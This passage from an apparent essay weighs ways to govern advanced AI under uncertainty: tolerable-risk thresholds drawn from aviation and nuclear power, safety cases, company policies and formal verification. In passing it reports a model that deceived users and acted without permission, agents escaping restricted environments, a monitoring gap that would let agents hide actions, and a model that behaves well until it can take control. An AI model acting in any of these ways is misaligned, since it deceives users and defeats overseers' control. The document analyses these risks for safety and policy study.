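A track record is the most obvious other source of evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short one establishes little. For an observer who began with no opinion, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time. Ten generations of AI models without a catastrophe would leave a one in twelve chance that the eleventh causes one. With no generations at all, the formula gives 50%, which reflects only the observer's starting assumption. The formula also assumes that the next generation is similar to the previous ones, which is doubtful when each is more capable than the last.

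Better estimates would need evidence about how often training produces aims that would lead a capable system to cause a catastrophe, how often developers notice in time, and whether serious incidents become rarer from one generation of systems to the next, for a given amount of use. Experiments and incident reports can help answer each of these questions, as the investigations of the Hugging Face attack did. Rice's theorem doesn't help answer them, because it rules out a universal certificate of safety whether the chance of disaster is tiny or overwhelming.

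Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject any universal numerical limit on what people can establish about software, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it and what they know about similar systems. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence about one is mostly indirect, and an honest estimate of the risk will cover a wide range. Governments and companies will have to decide how much risk to accept before anyone can narrow that range much.

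## Accepting a limited risk instead of a guarantee

Someone who gives up on a guarantee still has to decide which systems are safe enough to use. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have a procedure for this, and a developer could follow it for an AI system:

1. State the harm.
2. Set the highest rate of that harm that people will tolerate.
3. Gather evidence about the system's actual rate.
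4. Argue in a safety case that the actual rate is below the limit.
5. Monitor the system in use.
6. Withdraw the system if it exceeds the limit.

Suppose the shop in the refund example tolerates one misleading answer in 10,000 conversations. By the rule of three, its agent must complete about 30,000 test conversations without misleading anyone. The safety case must also explain why those conversations resemble real ones and why the agent probably did not recognise them as tests. Once the agent is in use, staff read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a week. If the agent is just within the limit, they should find a misleading answer about once every ten weeks. They switch the agent off if they find three in the same week, because an agent within the limit would produce that only about once in 6,500 weeks.

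This approach doesn't need a method that works for every program, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. The shop could still set the limit too high or test the wrong conversations, but those mistakes would cost customers money, which the shop can pay back.

A safety case covers a system's use "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so the one for the shop's agent would not cover the same model giving advice in a pharmacy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the development of the most capable models as well as their release, so a company might need a safety case before training such a model. The paper takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, but somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

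### Tolerable rates in other industries

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight-hours came from accident records. American regulators found that airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. They wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowed rate equally among them.

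The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The benchmark is ten times stricter for a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can escape. If the world's roughly 400 reactors all only just met the first benchmark, one core would suffer serious damage about every 25 years. The actual record is worse, with five meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in some 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000, though many of those years involved older designs. Navaie notes that nuclear regulators also require several layers of protection, regular audits of the assumptions behind the safety case, and an explicit analysis of uncertainty, rather than relying on a single estimate.

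Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets limits on the risk to individuals and the risk of large accidents, and it developed these limits partly for nuclear power. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, who has the risk imposed on them, but allows up to 1 in 1,000 for workers. The chance of an accident at a single site killing 50 or more people must be below 1 in 5,000 a year.

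| Body | Event | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulators | Catastrophe from one type of system fault | 1 in 10⁹ per flight-hour |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Serious core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Health and Safety Executive | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
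| Health and Safety Executive | Accident at one site killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year |

Applied to extinction, the British limits give tolerable risks that differ by a factor of about 80 million. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would fall within the limit for individuals, yet it amounts to an average of about 820,000 deaths a year. The limit for large accidents allows an average of one death per century from accidents that kill exactly 50 people. Keeping that average for an accident that kills everyone gives a tolerable risk of about 1 in 800 billion per year. The Health and Safety Executive intended neither limit for extinction. A government that borrowed one for superintelligence would first have to choose between them, and no test could confirm that a system met the stricter one.

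### Proposed thresholds for AI

Most proposals for AI avoid naming a probability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung gave the example of a threshold that would prohibit an AI system from raising the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points, but they specified neither number. They considered risk thresholds better in principle, but thought risk estimates too unreliable for developers to base decisions on directly. Instead, they recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which define what a system must not be able to do without stronger safeguards. They thought regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is too much.

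California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, takes the first step of the procedure by defining a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars in damage. It requires large developers to publish how they assess the risk, but it does not take the second step of setting a maximum probability.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that an AI system crosses its capability threshold for AI research if it doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before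 a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew.

OpenAI wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures a model's ability rather than its behavior, so two models could have the same score even if one of them routinely deceived its users.

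### Three ways to live with misalignment

Three papers from 2026 accept that perfect alignment is impossible but do not conclude that development must stop. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) considers robots that keep learning after people start using them. It bases its impossibility argument on values rather than computation. Somebody has to choose the values, the chosen values may conflict or leave out others, people's values change, and engineers may be unable to build every exception to those values into a robot. These difficulties make it very unlikely that a robot will always act as everyone thinks it should, but they do not rule out perfect obedience to a narrower standard, such as never entering a bedroom.

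Van Lier and colleagues compare the designer's task to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, but the builder can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. They would accept the risk that remains on three conditions:

- It is limited. Likelihood and severity both matter, but so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms could add up.
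- It is justified. The assessors must ask who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and whether those affected can obtain protection or compensation.
- The assessment is open to revision. Hotter summers have led to children burning themselves on playground equipment that used to be safe.

They propose introducing robots in four stages. Developers first test a robot and make sure its appearance does not mislead people about its abilities. Outside experts then decide where it may work, and they can refuse it or send it back to its developers. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital tries it out under supervision and establishes which learned behaviour is acceptable. People may have one at home only after this trial. If a robot later malfunctions, a monitoring team can remove it from the home, much as the authorities remove an aggressive dog.

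This is a sensible way to introduce a household robot, but it gives little support for accepting a small risk of extinction. Van Lier and colleagues write that "a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable", and an advocate of a halt could fully agree. Their last safeguard also depends on being able to remove the robot, and it might be impossible to remove a superintelligence that had copied itself to other computers. They leave open whether their framework suits language models.

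Großmann thinks of safety as a continuing social task. In his view, MIRI's demand that development stop until somebody solves alignment assumes that people can solve the problem once and for all. He expects new problems to keep appearing as AI changes what people can easily do. For example, few people used to file hundreds of objections to a planning decision because it took so much work. If AI agents make it easy, they could overwhelm a public office even if none of them breaks a rule. Großmann would have developers and the office respond together, and he wants the people who deploy agents to remain identifiable and accountable.

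His example exposes a gap in the procedure. Thousands of systems together harm the public office, even though each could have a satisfactory safety case. Somebody would also have to set a limit on their combined effect and monitor it.

Some researchers suggest aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, though people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Others see AI as a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will continue to control. He agrees that institutions shape these effects but points out that institutions also adapt to AI, which can create new risks. He also considers the objection that alignment only needs to prevent catastrophes, and replies that in a complex society nobody can reliably identify catastrophic risks in advance. This also makes limited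 risk harder to accept, since nobody can set a tolerable rate for a harm they have not thought of.

Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come could delay measures people need now. But a government could halt the training of larger models while protecting its public offices from existing ones. His argument gives a good reason not to rely on alignment alone, but no strong reason to reject a halt.

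### Agents that check one another

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a more unusual proposal in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in PNAS Nexus in April. They would give AI agents different aims, such as producing the best outcomes, following rules, finding the truth or exploring new ideas, and let them compete without a central controller. Disagreements between the agents should then stop any one of them from becoming dominant. The researchers use the halting problem and Gödel's theorems to argue that nobody can force a sufficiently general system to be aligned. Results of that kind support only claim A, that no single procedure works for every system, but the proposal could still be a good one.

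To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged debates between language models on ten ethical topics, including euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth. In one set-up, a human expert in AI ethics tried to unsettle a group of models that they class as proprietary, including ChatGPT and LLaMA. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to unsettle a group of open models. Participants took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments, grouping them by meaning and calculating an "opinion stability index" from each comment's meaning, emotional tone and complexity. They counted a sharp drop in the index as a change of opinion.

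The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, and their comments fell into a small, stable number of groups. The open models changed theirs far more often, mostly under the influence of the two disruptive models, and their comments formed more than 12 groups. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open models' diversity makes a collection of AI systems more resilient to harm.

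The experiment measured opinions, not harm, so it does not support that conclusion. No agent tried to seize resources or attack anything, so none had the chance to stop another from doing so. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of using open models, because one group faced a human opponent and the other an artificial one. LLaMA is also an awkward example of a proprietary model, since its developer, Meta, lets people download it.

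One worrying finding is that the disruptive models persuaded other open models to accept or tolerate subversive arguments. Easily persuaded agents are poorly suited to keeping a persuasive one in check. Agents can also spread misconduct by influencing one another, as seems to have happened in the Hugging Face attack. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible*, a sympathetic summary, notes that nobody has tested the idea on systems that run infrastructure or make medical decisions.

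A better test would give one agent a harmful task and measure how often the others notice and stop it, first with copies of the same model and then with different ones. Different models learn from much of the same text, so they might still fail in the same cases, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation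 or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

The guidelines cover training but not release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a level above which work must stop. They also recommend keeping unalterable records of what agents do, and monitoring that automatically pauses a run before it does harm. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers' performance reviews should take the results into account.

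In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether this would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. The post also discusses OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor and had pressed on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI thus applied something like the last step of the procedure before release, at some commercial cost.

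OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had cut off internet access, set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. By November it had extended its reviews beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

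Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports meant to quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models.

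The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone, and questioned commitments that other developers do not share. That objection has some force, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may not make the world much safer. But customers and governments can no longer count on Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fall short.

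Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it clarified that it may pause whenever it sees fit, though this does not commit it to pausing. Later that month it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in choosing its board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on how to choose these reviewers and what access to give them. The company later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks but, according to InfoCom, told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

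### Accidents that nobody can repeat

Aviation regulators can correct a bad estimate after a crash. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, American regulators estimated that the fault behind it would cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but they let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after a second crash in 2019, less than five months later, brought the death toll to 346. If a superintelligence caused human extinction, nobody would be left to make such a correction.

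Defenders of the procedure can reply that the limits could apply to smaller failures instead of the catastrophe itself. Nuclear engineers estimate the likelihood of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which fail often enough for their rates to be measured. AI developers could likewise set limits on how often agents escape from restricted environments, deceive their users or act without a monitor noticing, and stop when a model exceeds one of them. This is probably the best version of the response, and OpenAI's pause in September followed roughly this pattern. It works only if smaller failures come before the catastrophe and developers know how they lead to it. A model that behaved well until it could take control would not produce those earlier failures.

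People can also sometimes use theory to rule out an unrepeatable disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959, that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of its destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. His colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate that a fire in the atmosphere would lose energy faster than it produced it. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to make a similar calculation for losing control of a superintelligence. The companies have no comparable theory of how trained networks behave, so they would have to guess many of the numbers that Compton's colleagues could derive.

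### Who accepts the risk and who checks it

Most people a superintelligence might kill have not agreed to the risk, and many would see little of the benefit. Governments also impose risks without asking everyone affected, for instance when they approve a reactor or a flight path, but residents can vote, object and go to court, and survivors can claim compensation. No legislature represents everyone a superintelligence would endanger, and extinction would leave no survivors to compensate. The reactor example therefore justifies letting the public, rather than private parties, decide how much risk is tolerable. Altman and Brockman seem to agree. They say society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but they leave open what governments would do.

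Developers mostly assess themselves. The managers who can veto a training run at OpenAI work for the company that profits from it. One of Anthropic's roadmap goals is to check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the principles it has written for its model, Claude. As worded, the goal covers conflicts that Claude itself can detect, so the check could miss those that Claude fails to recognize.

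Outside reviewers make a difference. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The 737 MAX is also a warning against relying on a company's own checks, because American regulators had left much of its certification to Boeing's staff. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could make their safety cases easier to compare, but it would have to judge the companies that founded it.

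### The missing number

Even an independent reviewer would struggle to say whether an advanced system met a numerical risk limit, because nobody has a tested method for calculating its chance of causing a catastrophe. Navaie found that nine of ten alignment papers substantively discussed their limitations or the remaining risk. But in a separate audit of eight papers, hardly any included a structured list of uncertainties or quantified the remaining risk.

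Capability thresholds don't require a probability estimate, but they are getting harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for AI research. It said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work.

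Supporters of the procedure can fairly say that people will make decisions about AI with or without a precise number, and that a written argument others can attack is better than an executive's hunch. For many uses, rough evidence and close monitoring are enough, as they are for the shop. But for a system that might escape control for good, a developer who lacks the evidence to complete the fourth step should not go on to the fifth. A strict policy of accepting only a limited risk would therefore stop the most dangerous projects until somebody could show that they were within the limit.

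## Building only systems that can be verified

A developer who cannot estimate a system's chance of causing a catastrophe could instead build a system that someone can prove safe. Rice's theorem leaves this option open because the developer needs proofs only for a class of programs they choose. For example, if a programming language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program in that language eventually stops, so nobody who uses it has to solve the halting problem.

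Linux applies a similar rule to eBPF programs, small pieces of code that administrators can load into its kernel. A checker rejects a program unless it can show that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory. Some harmless programs fail this check, and their developers have to rewrite them. People who want to build only verifiable AI systems propose the same tradeoff on a much larger scale.

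### Proven parts and a judge

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop the proposal from their 2024 preprint. They start with a finite set of models that provably have some property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Any model built from these in a finite number of steps also has the property, and there are infinitely many such models.

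The last step of the cat network described earlier keeps its output between 0 and 1, as would the last step of a similar network for dogs. Multiplying or averaging two such outputs gives another number in that range, so an engineer can combine networks in these ways any number of times. Adding outputs isn't allowed because the sum can exceed 1, as 0.7 + 0.6 does. The proof that the combined output stays in range takes a couple of lines and covers networks of any size, but it doesn't show that any of them can recognise a cat.

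For models not assembled from proven parts, Melo and colleagues use the filter described earlier, which replaces any output that the judge J rejects with a default that J accepts. Suppose a neural network in an insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and proposes a dose. J approves the dose only if it keeps the total for the past hour at or below 3 units, and when the sensor reads below 4 millimoles per litre, J approves only a dose of zero. If J rejects a dose, the pump gives the default, which is also zero. The hourly total starts at zero and the pump gives only doses that J accepts, so the total never exceeds 3 units. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would hold even if the network were badly trained or an attacker had replaced it, provided that J and the pump still worked.

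The guarantee does not protect against too little insulin. If the network keeps proposing 10 units, J rejects every proposal and the pump delivers nothing. Every output then counts as aligned, even though a patient with type 1 diabetes could become dangerously ill within a day. An engineer could make the default a small regular dose and have J reject doses that are too low. But the right minimum depends on what the patient has eaten, how much they have exercised and whether the sensor is accurate, so J would have to predict what will happen in the patient's body.

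Melo and colleagues also assume that J accepts at least one output for every input. A chatbot can usually fall back on a polite refusal, but a system that lands aircraft has no default that is harmless in every situation. The construction guarantees that outputs satisfy J, whatever J is, so the same procedure could, as they point out, produce a provably misaligned model.

Only some rules can be checked exactly. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether transfers to one recipient stay below a daily cap, or whether the assistant has sent anything since its user revoked access. But checking whether an email contains personal information requires a classifier, which sometimes makes mistakes. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that, for a given amount of information, there is a best possible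 trade-off between missing violations and blocking legitimate emails, and that adding software that uses the same information cannot improve on it.

A gate that approves or blocks each action also cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the assistant asks to pay, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will come, and it cannot reverse the payment later. Young argues more broadly in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical, not just practical.

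### Making an agent stop

J can examine an output only after the model has produced it, so the model has to halt. A single answer from a language model always ends, because the surrounding software cuts it off after a fixed length. An agent calls the model repeatedly, feeding the results of each step into the next, and may never finish, so a judge that approves single answers provides no guarantee about the agent as a whole. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

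Guaranteed halting is not enough to make alignment decidable, though they claim it is. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some other program P for n steps, and outputs a harmful command if P has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, and it is harmless on every input exactly when P runs forever. Anyone who could always tell whether such programs are harmless could therefore solve the halting problem. The counter does make alignment decidable, because a system that always stops within a fixed number of steps can read only a limited amount of input, leaving finitely many cases to check.

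Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to reach it, so a limit meant to protect people would have to be far lower. An agent can also do lasting harm before it reaches its limit, for example by starting a copy of itself that has no limit.

Their other suggestion is to subtract from the system's reward a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs anything the system could gain by continuing. Unlike the counter, this works only if the trained system pursues the reward it was given. That is the question of inner alignment, which the construction was supposed to settle.

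### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The pump's judge had difficulty predicting the effects of a dose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes that prediction a separate component. The paper, whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee based on three components, each of which can be weak or strong.

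| Component | What it does | Weak version | Strong version | For the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the system's outputs, with the uncertainty | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for how food, exercise and insulin change a patient's glucose |
| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | A rule in ordinary language that another AI system interprets | Hand-written formal rules that cover safety comprehensively | Glucose stays between 4 and 10 millimoles per litre with at least a stated probability |
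| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, given the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a proven upper limit on the chance of failure | A proof that covers every dose the pump can give |

The 3-unit limit needed no world model, because it concerned only what the pump does and held whatever happened in the patient's body. Dalrymple and colleagues rank guarantees like this, which hold in all possible worlds, above any that depend on a model. Their scale for specifications ends with one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts", though they do not suggest that anyone could write it soon.

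The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can establish that the system or each of its outputs is acceptable. This makes the programme more flexible than requiring people to understand every neuron in a network. AI could also do much of the work that made the seL4 proof so expensive. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a system that only writes mathematical proofs and has little information about the world beyond mathematics and computer science. People would not have to trust it, because they could check its proofs with a few hundred lines of human-written code.

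Their design for a self-driving car includes a plan for when the world model is wrong. The car follows a full rulebook in the kinds of situation its designers modelled. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, using a smaller set of core rules and weaker assumptions about the car's surroundings.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, a pump that makes a decision every five minutes is guaranteed to meet its specification for a year with a probability of at least 90%. For a system that acts once a second, the guaranteed probability is 92% after a day and about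 7.5% after a month. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong prediction need not lead to harm, but the proof does not establish that.

Some risk therefore remains, and somebody has to decide whether to tolerate it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and their definition requires the specification to express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. Building only verifiable systems is thus closer to accepting a limited risk than the word "guaranteed" suggests, though the proof does add a precise list of the assumptions that could fail.

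### What people have verified so far

David Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, when the paper appeared. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with £59 million to develop tools for this approach and test them in areas such as energy networks. The programme has to close a large gap between the neural networks people have verified and the ones that worry them. In 2017, researchers proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks that had 300 internal units each. Later tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but mostly for modest properties, such as that small changes to a particular picture will not change its label. Large language models have many billions of parameters, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmless answer to check them against.

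Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, describes another route in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract the algorithm it had learned, and rewrote the algorithm as ordinary code. They then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also suits the method unusually well because everybody agrees on the right answer. A network that translates novels may contain an algorithm too, but a good translation has no formal definition, so nobody could prove that the extracted code produces one.

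*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) leaves the language model unverified and proves properties of the computations around it. In one example, a clinical tool reports 95% support for a recommendation, even though the official drug label it retrieved contradicts the recommendation's claim that the patient's kidney function is within the range permitted for the drug. Koomullil's software provably blocks an answer if the measured weight of the contradictions exceeds a threshold. But it relies on an AI model to notice the contradictions, and the proof assumes that the model does this correctly.

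Koomullil, who works for a company called Ascendr, also tested the software. It caught every contradiction he had planted in a public set of questions, but wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. In a separate test with an agent that worked on computer files, a gate with machine-checked proofs blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands. The other third got through, despite valid proofs, because the formal conditions did not cover them. As with the pump, a proof covers only the conditions somebody wrote down, and those may leave out the dangerous cases.

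### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson's August 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* challenges the idea of a reliable world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions for a prover to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Engineers have understood these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

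Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and it can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting one course of action. A car's designers might prove, for example, that it will not hit a pedestrian who moves in any direction at up to a certain speed. But allowing for more behaviour requires the car to be more cautious. If the model assumes that any pedestrian on the pavement could leap into the road at any moment, the car may have to drive very slowly in a busy street to be provably safe.

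They also argue that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such a system is possible, accurate world models must be too. This inference is weaker than they suggest, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The system's understanding might also be encoded in a neural network that no human expert could audit. And if only a dangerous system can produce a good enough model, the model would come too late to help people decide whether to build the system.

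Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it does not make the model accurate. They also concede a point close to Dickson's second one, that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes in the preprint *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises the more radical doubt that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a better answer to this doubt. They argue that existing theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can forbid a system from creating conditions where those theories might fail.

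Dickson's objection is strongest against promises about effects, such as "no patient will come to harm", and weakest against promises about a device's own behaviour, such as the 3-unit limit. Supporters often give examples of the second kind, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser's makers could prove that it refuses every sequence on a list. But whether a sequence outside the list would cause a plague depends on biology, and an advanced AI system might design one that would.

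Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods, but thinks many papers claim much more for it than they should.

### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go furthest, arguing in *Provably safe systems* that building general systems to meet provable requirements is the only way to guarantee that they are safe and controlled. If a guarantee is a proof, this is nearly true by definition. Their subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", is a stronger claim, because it implies that people cannot control a general system without a proof. In support, they write that if no proof of safety exists, malicious general systems will very likely find the vulnerabilities and exploit them. Like Hunt's claim about holes in safeguards, this does not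 show how likely people are to build a hostile system. But people might also use AI maliciously, so they have good reason to plan for hostile systems even if most developers build friendly ones.

The proposal to build only verifiable systems depends on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The hardware checks the proof and runs only code that has a valid one. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to make and release a virus. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless. The DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would also require proofs. An AI system could not prove something false, however intelligent it was, but it could still exploit a specification that failed to describe the danger.

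Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems deployed under this scheme would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would instead discover useful algorithms, and AI would help turn these into verified code. But somebody would have to train and run those networks before anybody had verified them. A laboratory could perhaps guarantee that a network's output goes only to a proof checker, but it would have to do so before the network became dangerous.

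They also postpone the hardest specification, which is how to express "don't drive humanity extinct" in formal terms, and suggest starting with easier problems such as secure computers and private communications. This is a sensible research plan, and solving those problems would be valuable in itself, but the proposal does not yet contain the requirement that makes a general system safe.

### The price of a certificate

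Gumbau Mezquita's rule is that a system can keep its certificate only if it has stopped changing. As explained earlier, the rule has an exception for systems that restrict which changes they can make, and the pump is one of these. Its network could learn a patient's habits every night without affecting the proof of the 3-unit limit, but a new limit for a growing child would need a new check.

Other restrictions limit a system's usefulness more. Gumbau Mezquita notes that if an agent must prove every action safe before taking it, it cannot take any safe action whose proof is too long. If designers limit how many steps ahead it can plan, it cannot foresee long-term consequences. If they cut it off from networks and machinery, it can answer questions but do little else.

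A strict rule allowing only verified systems would still permit many valuable uses, because engineers can describe their main danger in terms of a few measurable quantities. Examples include an insulin pump and a factory robot that must slow down when a person comes near, provided that its sensors detect the person. A system that diagnoses patients is much harder to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues give this example, with the specification that the system should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. Its world model would describe human physiology and the environmental causes of disease, a large part of medicine that doctors themselves don't fully understand. Such a system might save far more lives than a better pump, but the rule would keep it out of hospitals until somebody had formalised enough of medicine to verify it.

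A hospital might get some of the benefit by letting an unverified system suggest diagnoses to a doctor and connecting it to nothing else. The doctor would then have to judge each suggestion, with no proof that they would spot a bad one.

### Where narrow systems end

Gumbau Mezquita's distinction between narrow and general systems would not help a regulator. He counts a system as narrow if it works within a logic too weak to describe the whole numbers, and says that a system becomes as expressive as a general computer once it can multiply them repeatedly. Spreadsheets and compilers can do that, so a regulator who followed him would classify the verified compiler CompCert as general, along with a superintelligence.

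The European Union's AI Act calls a model general-purpose if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition covers large language models and excludes chess programs, but officials must still decide how wide the range has to be. The definition is also of little use for judging whether anyone can verify a system.

A better test for this response is whether the developer can list everything the system can do to the outside world and say when each action is acceptable. The pump passes because it can only deliver a dose. It would pass even if the network inside it were a large language model, as long as the model had no other way to affect anything. An internet connection for software updates could make it fail. A chatbot fails because its replies could contain instructions for almost anything.

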